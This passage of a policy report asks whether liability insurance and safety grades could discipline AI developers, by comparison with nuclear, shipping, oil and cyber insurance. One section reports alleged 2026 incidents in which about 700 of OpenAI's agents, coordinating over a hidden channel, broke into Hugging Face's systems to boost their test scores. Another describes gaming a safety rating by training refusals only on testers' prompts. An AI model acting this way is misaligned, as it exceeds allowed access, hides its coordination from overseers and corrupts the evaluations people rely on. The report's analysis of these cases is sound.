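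All four conditions for insurance to discipline firms held in Michigan. Federal law required owners to buy cover, the age and material of a tank predicted leaks, insurers priced accordingly, and the extra premium outweighed the saving from a cheap tank. The risk was also unusually easy to assess, because insurers could learn from well over a thousand leaks a year in the state before the change and could get a tank's age and material from a form.

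### Pollution insurance in China

China has been testing pollution liability insurance since 2007, and in 2013 the government began pilots that made it compulsory for some high-risk firms, such as those handling heavy metals. Some researchers find that insured firms pollute less, while others find that firms pollute more once they have cover. Either could happen in the care model, depending on whether the premium changes with the firm's conduct.

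The Chinese studies also have problems that Michigan's experience largely avoided. Officials tend to require insurance from the dirtiest firms, so a simple comparison with uninsured firms makes insurance look harmful. A city that promotes insurance may also tighten its inspections, which makes insurance look better than it is. Many researchers measure everyday emissions, such as sulphur dioxide, although the policies mainly pay for sudden accidents. A factory can cut its emissions with a chimney filter and still have a badly maintained chemical store. This evidence doesn't strongly favour either side of the dispute until a study shows how accidents changed at firms that had no choice about being insured.

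### Shipowners' mutuals and classification societies

Shipping, unlike American nuclear power, has mutual insurance for harm to other people. Twelve mutuals, called protection and indemnity clubs, insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against liability for harms such as oil spills, injured sailors and damaged cargo. Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs share anything above that. Members can owe a retrospective premium, known as a supplementary call.

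The clubs tie this cover to the safety judgments of outside classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, which write technical rules for hulls and machinery and send surveyors to check ships against them. Under a typical club's rules, a ship has to stay "in class" with a society the club approves. Its owner must finish the repairs the society asks for on time and let the club see the society's records. If the owner breaks these rules, the club may refuse to pay a claim.

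This is a pass-or-fail condition, like NEIL's rule about INPO membership, but it covers repairs as well as membership, so owners have some financial reason to make the specific repairs a surveyor demands. Public law reinforces it, because an international convention requires any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo to have a certificate of insurance. Most governments and lenders also want to see class certificates, so losing class causes an owner serious problems besides the loss of insurance.

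The weak point is that the owner pays the classification society and can change to another. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner had moved it from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA the year before. The leading societies already had an agreement meant to stop owners from changing society to escape repairs. It required the new society to make sure overdue work was done. The Erika was in class and had a club's cover when it sank, so the agreement worked as written but did not stop a dangerous ship from sailing.

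Clubs can protect themselves by sending their own surveyors, particularly to older ships. They can also drop a classification society from their approved list, which would be a severe penalty because the society's customers would have to leave. That threat puts pressure on the inspectors as well as the firms they inspect. Nothing in the American nuclear system puts similar pressure on INPO.

Serious losses at sea have become much rarer since the 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much the clubs contributed. Double hulls, satellite navigation and stricter port inspections arrived in the same period. Nearly every large ship belongs to a club, so there is no good comparison group. Many of the ships outside the clubs are old tankers evading sanctions, which would have more accidents whoever insured them.

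### Law firms and police departments

Large American law firms also insure one another through the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which a group of them founded in 1979, when ordinary insurers were raising prices for malpractice insurance. The society runs a telephone line for members facing an ethical problem, advises them on avoiding claims, and encourages each firm to put a partner in charge of preventing losses. Partners at competing firms will discuss their near-misses with the society because its other members share the cost of a mistake.

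In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff sort liability insurers' activities into seven kinds, from pricing and contract design to research and dealings with public regulators, and examine how far lawyers' insurers engage in each. They think these activities can fairly be called regulation. But their categories describe what insurers do, which may not reduce mistakes. Lawyers could call an insurer's telephone line often, for example, and still make as many mistakes. Firms that already cared about avoiding claims may also have been the keenest to join these insurers, just as the most confident utilities may have joined Nuclear Mutual.

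Many small American towns can't afford to pay a large judgment against their police, so they join an insurance pool with other towns. The pool can ask for better training, new rules on the use of force, or the removal of a particular officer. A town that refuses may have to pay more for coverage or leave the pool.

In 2010 a California insurance pool cancelled the cover of Maywood, a small city near Los Angeles whose police had been the subject of a series of expensive claims. The city had failed to meet the pool's conditions. Maywood couldn't find affordable insurance elsewhere, so it disbanded its police department and paid the county sheriff to patrol instead.

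The pool could be strict because it had many other members and because the sheriff could take over at once, so cancelling the cover didn't leave the residents without police. NEIL would find this harder, because nobody can replace a large reactor's output at the same price the next day. An insurer's willingness to cancel cover seems to depend a good deal on how it would affect everyone else.

Insurance pools don't cover the police departments that cost the most. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago generally pay settlements out of their own budgets, so no insurer can demand anything of them. Cyber insurance has many large corporate customers, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses it as a warning that insurers may do little for AI safety.

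### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon blowout proposed something close to the nuclear arrangement for the oil industry. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, called for an industry safety institute modelled on INPO. The institute would audit drilling companies and could hold them to account by requiring them to report their scores to their boards and insurers. In principle, insurers would then have had a common measure of each company's safety.

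The commission thought an institute could work because one company's accident had hurt the whole industry, as the accident at Three Mile Island had. It also saw that oil would be harder than nuclear power, because reactors stay in one place and use a few known designs, while rigs move between very different wells. Oil companies also guard their technology from one another and worry about antitrust law. But the government owns the oil under the seabed and could make membership of the institute a condition of drilling there.

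Nobody knows whether the scores would have been accurate. BP, which operated the well, reportedly had an excellent recent safety record in the Gulf of Mexico. Its record elsewhere was much worse and included a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had concentrated on personal injuries and neglected the hazards that cause explosions. An insurer looking mainly at injury rates in the Gulf might have given BP a discount.

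A safety survey of the rig a few weeks before the blowout found it "relatively strong" in many of the basics of managing safety, but 46% of the crew thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. An auditor who combined these answers into a single score could easily have hidden the answer about reprisals, which mattered most.

Ordinary insurance had not made offshore drilling as safe in America as in Europe. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters, though many of the same companies worked in both places. Some of them probably also had the same insurers in both, since the London market covers rigs worldwide. The commission attributed the difference to regulation and culture.

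According to early reports, premiums rose after the spill by 15 to 25% in shallow water and by up to 50% for deepwater rigs. Because the increases depended on water depth, a careful deepwater driller would have paid more than a careless one near the shore, and neither could have avoided the increase by being safer.

The law also gave companies little reason to buy enough insurance to cover a disaster. It capped liability for most spill damages at $75 million, with exceptions for clean-up costs and cases such as gross negligence. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but smaller drillers feared they couldn't afford the premiums. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, announced a plan that might provide $10 billion to $20 billion of cover for each drilling operation, and others suggested mutual funds. Congress never passed the increase, and by 2023 regulators had raised the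 cap only for inflation, to about $168 million. BP largely insured itself, and the spill eventually cost it more than $60 billion.

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside its main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, although the commission had specifically warned against this. Oil executives had told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected what almost any operator could manage rather than best practice. The institute had also spent years opposing a federal requirement for safety management systems, which regulators introduced only after the blowout.

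The centre publishes guidance, collects incident reports from its members, and accredits the firms that audit operators' safety systems. It publishes results for the industry as a whole and doesn't grade individual companies as INPO grades plants, so an insurer that wanted to charge careless drillers more would have had to send its own engineers to identify them. No insurer is publicly known to set premiums by the centre's work. The US government also didn't require companies to join before they could drill.

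## What AI developers are liable for and insured against

BP paid for most of the Deepwater Horizon spill itself, so it never needed an insurer's approval to drill. The largest AI developers may be in a similar position. The first of the four conditions, that they need liability insurance, holds only if courts could make them pay more than they can afford. Insurers must also sell them this cover before they can threaten to withdraw it.

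### What a developer could owe a stranger

No American law makes AI developers pay automatically for the harm their models do. A victim has to sue, usually for negligence or under product liability law. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer had a duty to protect people like them, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and caused the harm as a result. Under product liability law, the victim must show that the product was defective, for example because its design was unsafe, but doesn't always have to prove carelessness.

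The law is unsettled on whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a 14-year-old's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in its conversations. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

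AI developers also can't count on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks the law may protect them less because their models help create the content, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

Proving causation may be the hardest part of a liability claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that outsiders can't easily see why a model behaved as it did, and that several companies may have built and adapted it. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, it is fairly clear that a patient could hold the local firm responsible, but much less clear that they could hold the American developer responsible.

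Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a successful cyberattack on a port from 3 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, and then an attack succeeds. Without further evidence, there is a 2 in 5 (40%) chance that the attack happened because of the model. Civil courts normally require proof that the model more likely than not caused the attack, so the developer would owe nothing. If the model had raised the yearly chance to 7 in 1,000, the figure would be 57%, and the developer might owe the whole loss. Records of what the attacker asked the model could show whether it caused the attack, but the developer holds them.

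Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. It can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The state's safety law for frontier developers, also from 2025, does less for victims because only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) shut down a payment network and shops lost a day's sales, many courts would reject the shops' claims because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

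This uncertainty reduces the demand for insurance. If an accident would do $10 billion of harm and the developer sees a 20% chance that a court would make it pay, its expected liability for that accident is $2 billion. Reactor operators can't discount their liability so easily, because the Price-Anderson Act can make them waive most of their legal defences after the worst accidents. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that ordinary liability doesn't make frontier developers careful enough, partly because they are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars.

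The planned industry body could raise developers' liability without involving an insurer. Courts consider an industry's normal practice when they decide what reasonable care is, so a developer that had ignored the body's standards would be easier to sue. A bad grade could also be useful evidence if the plaintiff's lawyers could obtain it.

### The 2026 break-ins as insurance claims

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with its usual safeguards against dangerous cyber activity switched off. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a later court complaint, which alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack to get data that would improve their test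 scores.

Hugging Face's clearest loss was the work of investigating the breach. It used an AI model to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and help contain the breach, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. California's anti-hacking law lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking it for damage, so Hugging Face may have a claim even if its losses were purely financial.

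Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on cyber defence. A liability insurer might not have paid for that, because it covers what its customer legally owes, and policies usually forbid voluntary payments without the insurer's consent.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, filed the lawsuit on 29 September. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, and it wants a court order to stop OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission. CNBC reported that this appears to be the first public case to try to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Because the non-profit does not seek damages, even a complete victory would probably cost OpenAI's insurers no more than legal fees. OpenAI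 calls the suit "completely without merit".

Proving the suit's claims could also make it harder to collect insurance money. The anti-hacking law applies to people who act knowingly, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI's staff of "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness". But California law doesn't let insurers cover a policyholder's wilful wrongdoing, so a victim who proved that OpenAI had acted deliberately might win damages that OpenAI would have to pay itself. Some security researchers think that somebody set up the test environment badly, and an insurer would find it harder to refuse a claim based on that kind of mistake.

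No settlement with Hugging Face or insurance payment for the break-in has become public, although either could have happened privately. If Hugging Face had cyber insurance, its insurer might have paid for the investigation and could then normally sue OpenAI to recover the money. The complaint lists other victims of OpenAI's agents, including RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and Australian government websites. But even if OpenAI owed twenty such victims $5 million each, the total would be $100 million, which a large developer could pay without insurance. The break-ins are good evidence that agents can harm strangers, but much weaker evidence that developers need liability insurance.

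### What insurers exclude and what they sell

AI developers buy the same kinds of policy as other large companies, including general liability insurance, which covers claims for injury, property damage and defamation. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an AI loss because nothing excludes it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) also says that many AI losses still fall within ordinary policies.

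Insurers have begun to close this gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation, while a narrower one leaves physical harm covered. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

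That number overstates how far insurers have retreated, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, one of three large insurers that asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that if they impose such exclusions, it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

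The broadest AI exclusions are a greater risk to developers than to other businesses. The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. A bakery with that clause could lose cover for a claim about its chatbot, but a developer could lose cover for nearly everything it does. Courts read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, so an insurer might still have to pay if its definition of AI were too vague.

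Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from an AI mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, claims will average $10 million a year and will nearly always be between $3 million and $20 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single fault affects them all, claims will still average $10 million a year, but on average one year in 100 will bring $1 billion in claims and the rest will bring none. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault that causes losses at many companies at once.

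A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Its customers include companies that design models and companies that use them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). The specialist insurer Armilla tests a customer's models before covering them, and refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis.

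These policies can have large gaps. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes in its IPO filing that developers can't fully control what their models do. A policy with a black-box exclusion might not cover the model that a developer bought it to insure.

The largest reported policy is OpenAI's. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks through Aon. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) adds that another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of liability cover that every site with a large reactor must have.

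Anthropic's IPO filing warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to insure a catastrophe caused by AI, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies about to sell shares have a legal reason to list every danger, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, also says cover is lacking. He told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

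Developers therefore want more insurance than they can get, but unlike reactor operators, they do not depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic already operate without the cover they would need for a very large loss, so no insurer can threaten to withdraw that cover.

The policies developers do have give insurers a little more power than the coverage limits suggest. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, explains that policies for professional mistakes and for directors usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. A developer whose insurer refuses to renew could therefore lose cover for models it released years ago, unless it buys an extension or finds a new insurer willing to cover earlier mistakes.

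### Policies that depend on an audit

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up co-founded by the former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, sells the closest thing to AI insurance tied to a safety rating. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents that businesses use, such as programs that answer customers' calls.

A vendor that wants the certificate goes through an audit of its policies and technical safeguards. Accredited auditors collect the evidence, and AIUC runs the technical tests. According to LRQA, an inspection company that works with AIUC, these tests include thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The vendor must renew the certificate each year. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a piece aimed at recruits, says that vendors whose systems test as safer get better insurance terms, while those with riskier systems must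 fix the problems before they can get cover. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, earned the certificate and then bought a policy for its voice agents.

In principle, the product goes further than the nuclear policies, because AIUC can base its terms on the audit and refuse cover until the vendor fixes the problems. At launch, Kvist compared the standard to a car insurer's discount for airbags, according to Fortune (2025). The size of AIUC's discount isn't public, so its effect on vendors is hard to judge.

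Vendors also have a reason to buy insurance apart from the discount. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small vendors need it to win contracts, because large customers want to know that somebody will pay if an agent goes wrong. All three work for or advise AIUC, so they have an interest in this being true, but it is plausible. A start-up that loses its certificate might lose its biggest customer, which would cost it far more than a higher premium.

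The same article gives a counterexample for large developers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI and others soon made similar promises. These companies didn't need an insurer to reassure their customers, because their own promises to pay were enough. Small vendors bought insurance to match those promises. The first condition therefore holds best for firms that build products on other companies' models, and worst for the few firms that train the most dangerous models.

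AIUC's policies also cover different harms, such as leaked data, defamatory answers and faulty actions by an agent, which usually hurt the vendor's own customers. A terrorist who used a frontier model to design a virus would hurt strangers on a much larger scale. Trout and colleagues admit that nobody yet has good models of the risks from frontier systems.

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, a critic quoted by Zeltser, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears.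 The Lloyd's of London insurance market backs the company, so other insurers may bear much of it.

### How much could a developer pay by itself?

Because of its IPO, Anthropic now has the clearest public accounts of any developer that mainly sells AI. At the end of June 2026, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion, or roughly $183 million a day. The table compares that revenue with the amounts insurers offer.

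| Amount | What it is | Time Anthropic takes to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | 7 hours |
| $300 million | Highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI cover | 1.6 days |
| $500 million | Loss at one company that Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb | 2.7 days |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement with authors | 8 days |
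| $131.7 billion | Anthropic's cash and short-term investments | Nearly 2 years |

These losses would be harder to bear than revenue suggests. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% that quarter, so it made about $1.8 billion after running costs, only a little more than the authors' settlement. A loss of that size would hurt the company but not come close to bankrupting it. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that Anthropic was already using some of its own money for the settlement when it had raised only $32 billion.

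The judgment-proof argument for compulsory insurance, that developers could not pay the damages they owe, no longer holds for the largest developers, at least for small and medium-sized accidents. Anthropic has more than twice the cash needed to pay for a $56.8 billion nuclear accident, the worst case in operators' risk assessments. The argument still holds for smaller developers, since a start-up with $200 million could release a dangerous model and go bankrupt after the first large claim.

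The argument still holds for the largest catastrophes. A pandemic started with a model's help could cost trillions of dollars, and Anthropic would also have other creditors. It owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it can't cancel, and thezvi puts its total computing commitments at around $800 billion. Its bonds are rated BB+, just below investment grade, so if it applied to a mutual with NEIL's rules, it would have to post collateral despite all its cash.

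Anthropic's expected market value is more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Victims of a catastrophe couldn't collect that amount, because the shares would collapse afterward. But the value still matters for deterrence, because shareholders would lose it if the company went bankrupt.

Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would do $500 billion of damage, the precaution is worth $500 million a year, and owners with $1 trillion at stake have reason to pay that much for it if they expect to be held fully liable. If the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage, the precaution is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $1 billion to the owners, because they can lose at most $1 trillion, so they would turn it down if it cost $2 billion a year. If they expected only a 20% chance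 of having to pay for the damage, the precaution would be worth $200 million a year to them.

Available insurance can't correct this. On a $300 million policy, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge a developer $300,000 more a year for skipping the precaution, which Anthropic earns in less than three minutes. The Price-Anderson Act's liability limit creates the same problem for reactors. Bloomberg Law adds that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does civilization-scale harm, since there might be nobody left to pay a claim or collect on one.

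Large developers may still want small policies for other reasons. A policy can show investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that large firms also buy insurance to get help handling claims and preventing accidents. But a developer that disliked its insurer's demands could give up these benefits without risking its business.

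Executives may need insurance more than their companies do. Directors' and officers' insurance protects them from paying personally if they are sued over how they ran the company. David Sacks has suggested that this insurance could help enforce a voluntary agreement between AI companies on internal controls. If staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to refuse to cover the executives.

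A claim that a company could easily pay could ruin an executive with $50 million, so the threat Sacks identifies may be stronger than any premium. But it could also lead executives to discourage written safety reports. Insurers create a similar problem when they ask a developer for its test results. Halbreich warns that an insurer may later use answers like these to refuse a claim.

### Captive insurers

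A large company that can't buy enough cover, or doesn't want to answer an insurer's questions, can set up a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only that company. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had discussed doing this. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks, according to a Greek summary of the same report, Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*.

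Even an accurate bad grade from the industry body would have no financial effect on a developer insured by a captive, an insurer it owns. Suppose the developer puts $5 billion into the captive and pays it a premium of $100 million a year. The captive invests the money and pays claims against the developer. If the captive doubles the premium after a bad grade, the developer pays it another $100 million, but the developer and the captive together are no poorer. The captive could also refuse to renew the policy, but its directors answer to the developer and would have little reason to embarrass it.

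A captive can still help victims, because it sets aside money for claims before an accident that the parent might otherwise spend on computing power. State regulators check that captives have enough capital to pay expected claims, but they don't inspect the parent's models.

Outsiders regain some influence if the captive buys reinsurance. If the captive keeps the first $1 billion of any loss and pays reinsurers to cover the next $500 million, the reinsurers can ask to see the developer's safety tests and charge more after a bad grade. But they would have influence only over the part they covered. If they became too demanding, the developer could put another $500 million into the captive and do without them.

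Captives also weaken the threat to executives. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has let companies use captives for directors' and officers' insurance since 2022, with exceptions for conduct such as deliberate fraud. A developer whose ordinary insurer objected to its safety record could move at least some of this cover to a captive.

NEIL's other members have their own money at stake when INPO gives a plant a bad grade. A captive owned by a single company has no other members, so Trout would not allow one to meet the insurance requirement he proposes.

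## Whether a safety rating stays accurate when money depends on it

Even if AI developers depended on an outside insurer, its prices would be only as accurate as the safety grades used to set them. The second of the four conditions, that the rating tracks risk, requires both that developers with worse grades be more likely to cause a large loss and that this remain true once developers can save money by improving their grades without improving their safety.

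The first requirement is hard to check when losses are rare. Suppose an industry body grades ten developers perfectly. Five have a 1% chance of a large loss each year and get good grades, while the other five have a 3% chance and get bad ones. Over ten years, the good group would average 0.5 losses in total and the bad group 1.5. But the good group would have about a 38% chance of suffering at least as many losses as the bad one, so a decade of claims could make a perfect rating look worthless. Michigan's fuel tank insurers avoided this problem because they had enough leaks to learn from.

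The second requirement can fail even if the body is honest. Suppose a developer has a bad grade because users can talk its model into helping with cyberattacks. It could fix the underlying weakness for $20 million, or spend $1 million training the model to refuse the requests that the testers use. The developer will choose the cheaper option whether a good grade saves $5 million or $50 million in premiums, so a heavier penalty for a bad grade doesn't help on its own.

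The penalty makes the real repair the better choice only if testers catch the cheap fix often enough. If they catch it half the time and leave the bad grade in place, the cheap fix costs the developer an average of $1 million plus half the penalty. The real repair then costs less if the penalty exceeds $38 million. A cheap fix that raises the grade is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up.

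### Why INPO keeps its findings secret

INPO depends on plant workers telling it things they could keep to themselves. Through one of its main programmes, long known as SEE-IN, it collects information about mishaps, works out what went wrong and sends the lessons to other plants. A worker who admits to skipping a step may prevent the same mistake elsewhere, but has less reason to admit it if a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer could read the report.

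In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for its copies of these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, because INPO had supplied them on the understanding that the agency wouldn't pass them on. A district judge twice sided with the NRC, and appeals judges sent the case back to him both times. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It held that the government can withhold commercial information that somebody gives it voluntarily and wouldn't normally make public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

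The decision protects INPO's secrecy without showing that candour depends on it. In 1991 an appeals panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO, but the full court threw out the panel's ruling and adopted a rule that made the testimony unnecessary. The NRC could have ordered operators to hand over the reports. The district judge thought it better not to, based on a plausible prediction that compulsion would make the reports less candid, accurate and timely.

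The ruling is also limited to requests made to a public agency, so it doesn't stop an accident victim from asking a court to make a company produce its records. An AI industry body that shared reports with a federal agency could probably keep them from journalists, but its members might worry more about victims' lawyers obtaining them.

INPO's findings are secret from the public, but several organizations with power over a plant see some of them.

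| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| The plant's owner | The full report and the grade |
| Other operators' chief executives | Every plant's grade, once a year |
| NRC | The full report, which its staff may read at the plant or at INPO's office in Atlanta |
| NEIL | The grades, at INPO's office and without copies |
| ANI | Unclear: it keeps in touch with INPO, but may not see the grades |
| The public | Neither the reports nor the grades |

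The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO limits how the regulator uses its access. The NRC pursues INPO's findings itself only when there is a significant safety problem and it has no other reasonable way to do its job, because INPO has its own system for getting operators to fix faults. NRC staff may watch several INPO evaluations a year if the operators agree, but regional staff don't normally watch one in their own region. This keeps the officials who regulate a plant from listening while its workers talk to INPO. The agreement isn't legally binding, and the NRC can depart from it. *Updated Memorandum of Agreement* (Andersen, 2010) describes a revision that changed only the name of an INPO product, so these terms probably lasted at least until then.

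GAO, Congress's audit office, examined whether the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight and found no evidence that it did. The candour argument has to be that plants speak freely because the consequences of INPO's findings are limited and fairly predictable, not because there are never any.

Operators apparently still talk to INPO's inspectors even though money depends on the grades, but as far as outsiders can tell, the amount is small. A surcharge worth a few hours of electricity gives a manager little reason to coach staff before an inspection, whereas a surcharge of $100 million would give the company a reason to have lawyers sit in on the interviews. The fourth condition, that a bad grade costs more than risky conduct gains, therefore makes the second harder to meet, because a penalty large enough to change an operator's behaviour may also change what its workers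 tell the inspectors.

Cyber insurance shows how this can happen. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack. The lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the victims might use it in court. The insurer then loses information it needs to learn which safeguards work. Cristian Trout, who is much more hopeful about insurance, agrees that this happens and adds that the lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

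An industry body could protect candour by keeping reports of mishaps separate from the grade it gives the insurer. The reports would go to other developers and never affect a premium, and the insurer would see only an overall grade. INPO's arrangement with NEIL works roughly this way. The separation is imperfect, though, because inspectors base the grade partly on what staff tell them.

### Who could grade an AI developer?

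The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, publishes guidance and helps its members share information about risks, but it doesn't grade its members. The industry body that three of the founders are planning might do so one day.

Outside evaluators publish findings about particular models, and much of this work measures what a model can do. METR, a non-profit, for example, tests how well models carry out long tasks. An insurer would also need to know how good a model's safeguards are, because a capable model with strong safeguards may be less likely to cause a claim than a weaker model without them.

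The field is also small enough that the same people can hold roles at both evaluators and insurers. Trout and colleagues disclose that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the insurance start-up AIUC, sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. This gives AIUC useful expertise, but it would make METR a less independent check on AIUC's judgment.

State laws could provide some of the information needed for a safety rating. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. An auditor could check whether a developer does what it has promised, but a developer could do well in the audit by promising very little.

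Some reformers want private verification organizations to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these organizations would lose no money if they were wrong. It prefers a model like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars. Insurers pay for crashes, so they want the ratings to be accurate.

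That protects well against dishonest raters, but carmakers can still design their cars for the test. The institute once tested one kind of front-corner crash only on the driver's side. In 2016 it examined seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in that test and found that only one protected the front passenger equally well. It then began rating the passenger's side too. The institute could find this problem because it can buy a car and crash it, whereas an AI evaluator can't buy a model that the developer hasn't released.

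Evaluators placed inside the companies could see unreleased models, internal test results and disagreements among the staff. They would be the closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors, especially if they visited several developers and could compare them. To grade the developers, they would also need a common scale, and the developers would have to let them share the results with an insurer.

No body is publicly known to grade frontier developers by inspecting them from the inside, as INPO grades nuclear plants. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gives leading developers letter grades, but it relies mainly on public information and what the companies choose to tell it. AIUC issues certificates that insurers already use, but they cover agents that businesses deploy. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that checking frontier models is largely up to the companies that develop them, or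 to contractors who test the finished product.

### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have trouble telling careful AI companies from careless ones, because they had the same trouble with computer security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss expanding cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, faster than the government could write rules. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it has mostly helped companies pay for attacks and done little to prevent them.

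Their explanation begins with insurers' lack of data. California passed a law in 2002 that made companies disclose thefts of personal information, and other states followed. Companies kept most other attacks private because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Insurers therefore started with policies for data breaches, the one kind of attack they could count. They later built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

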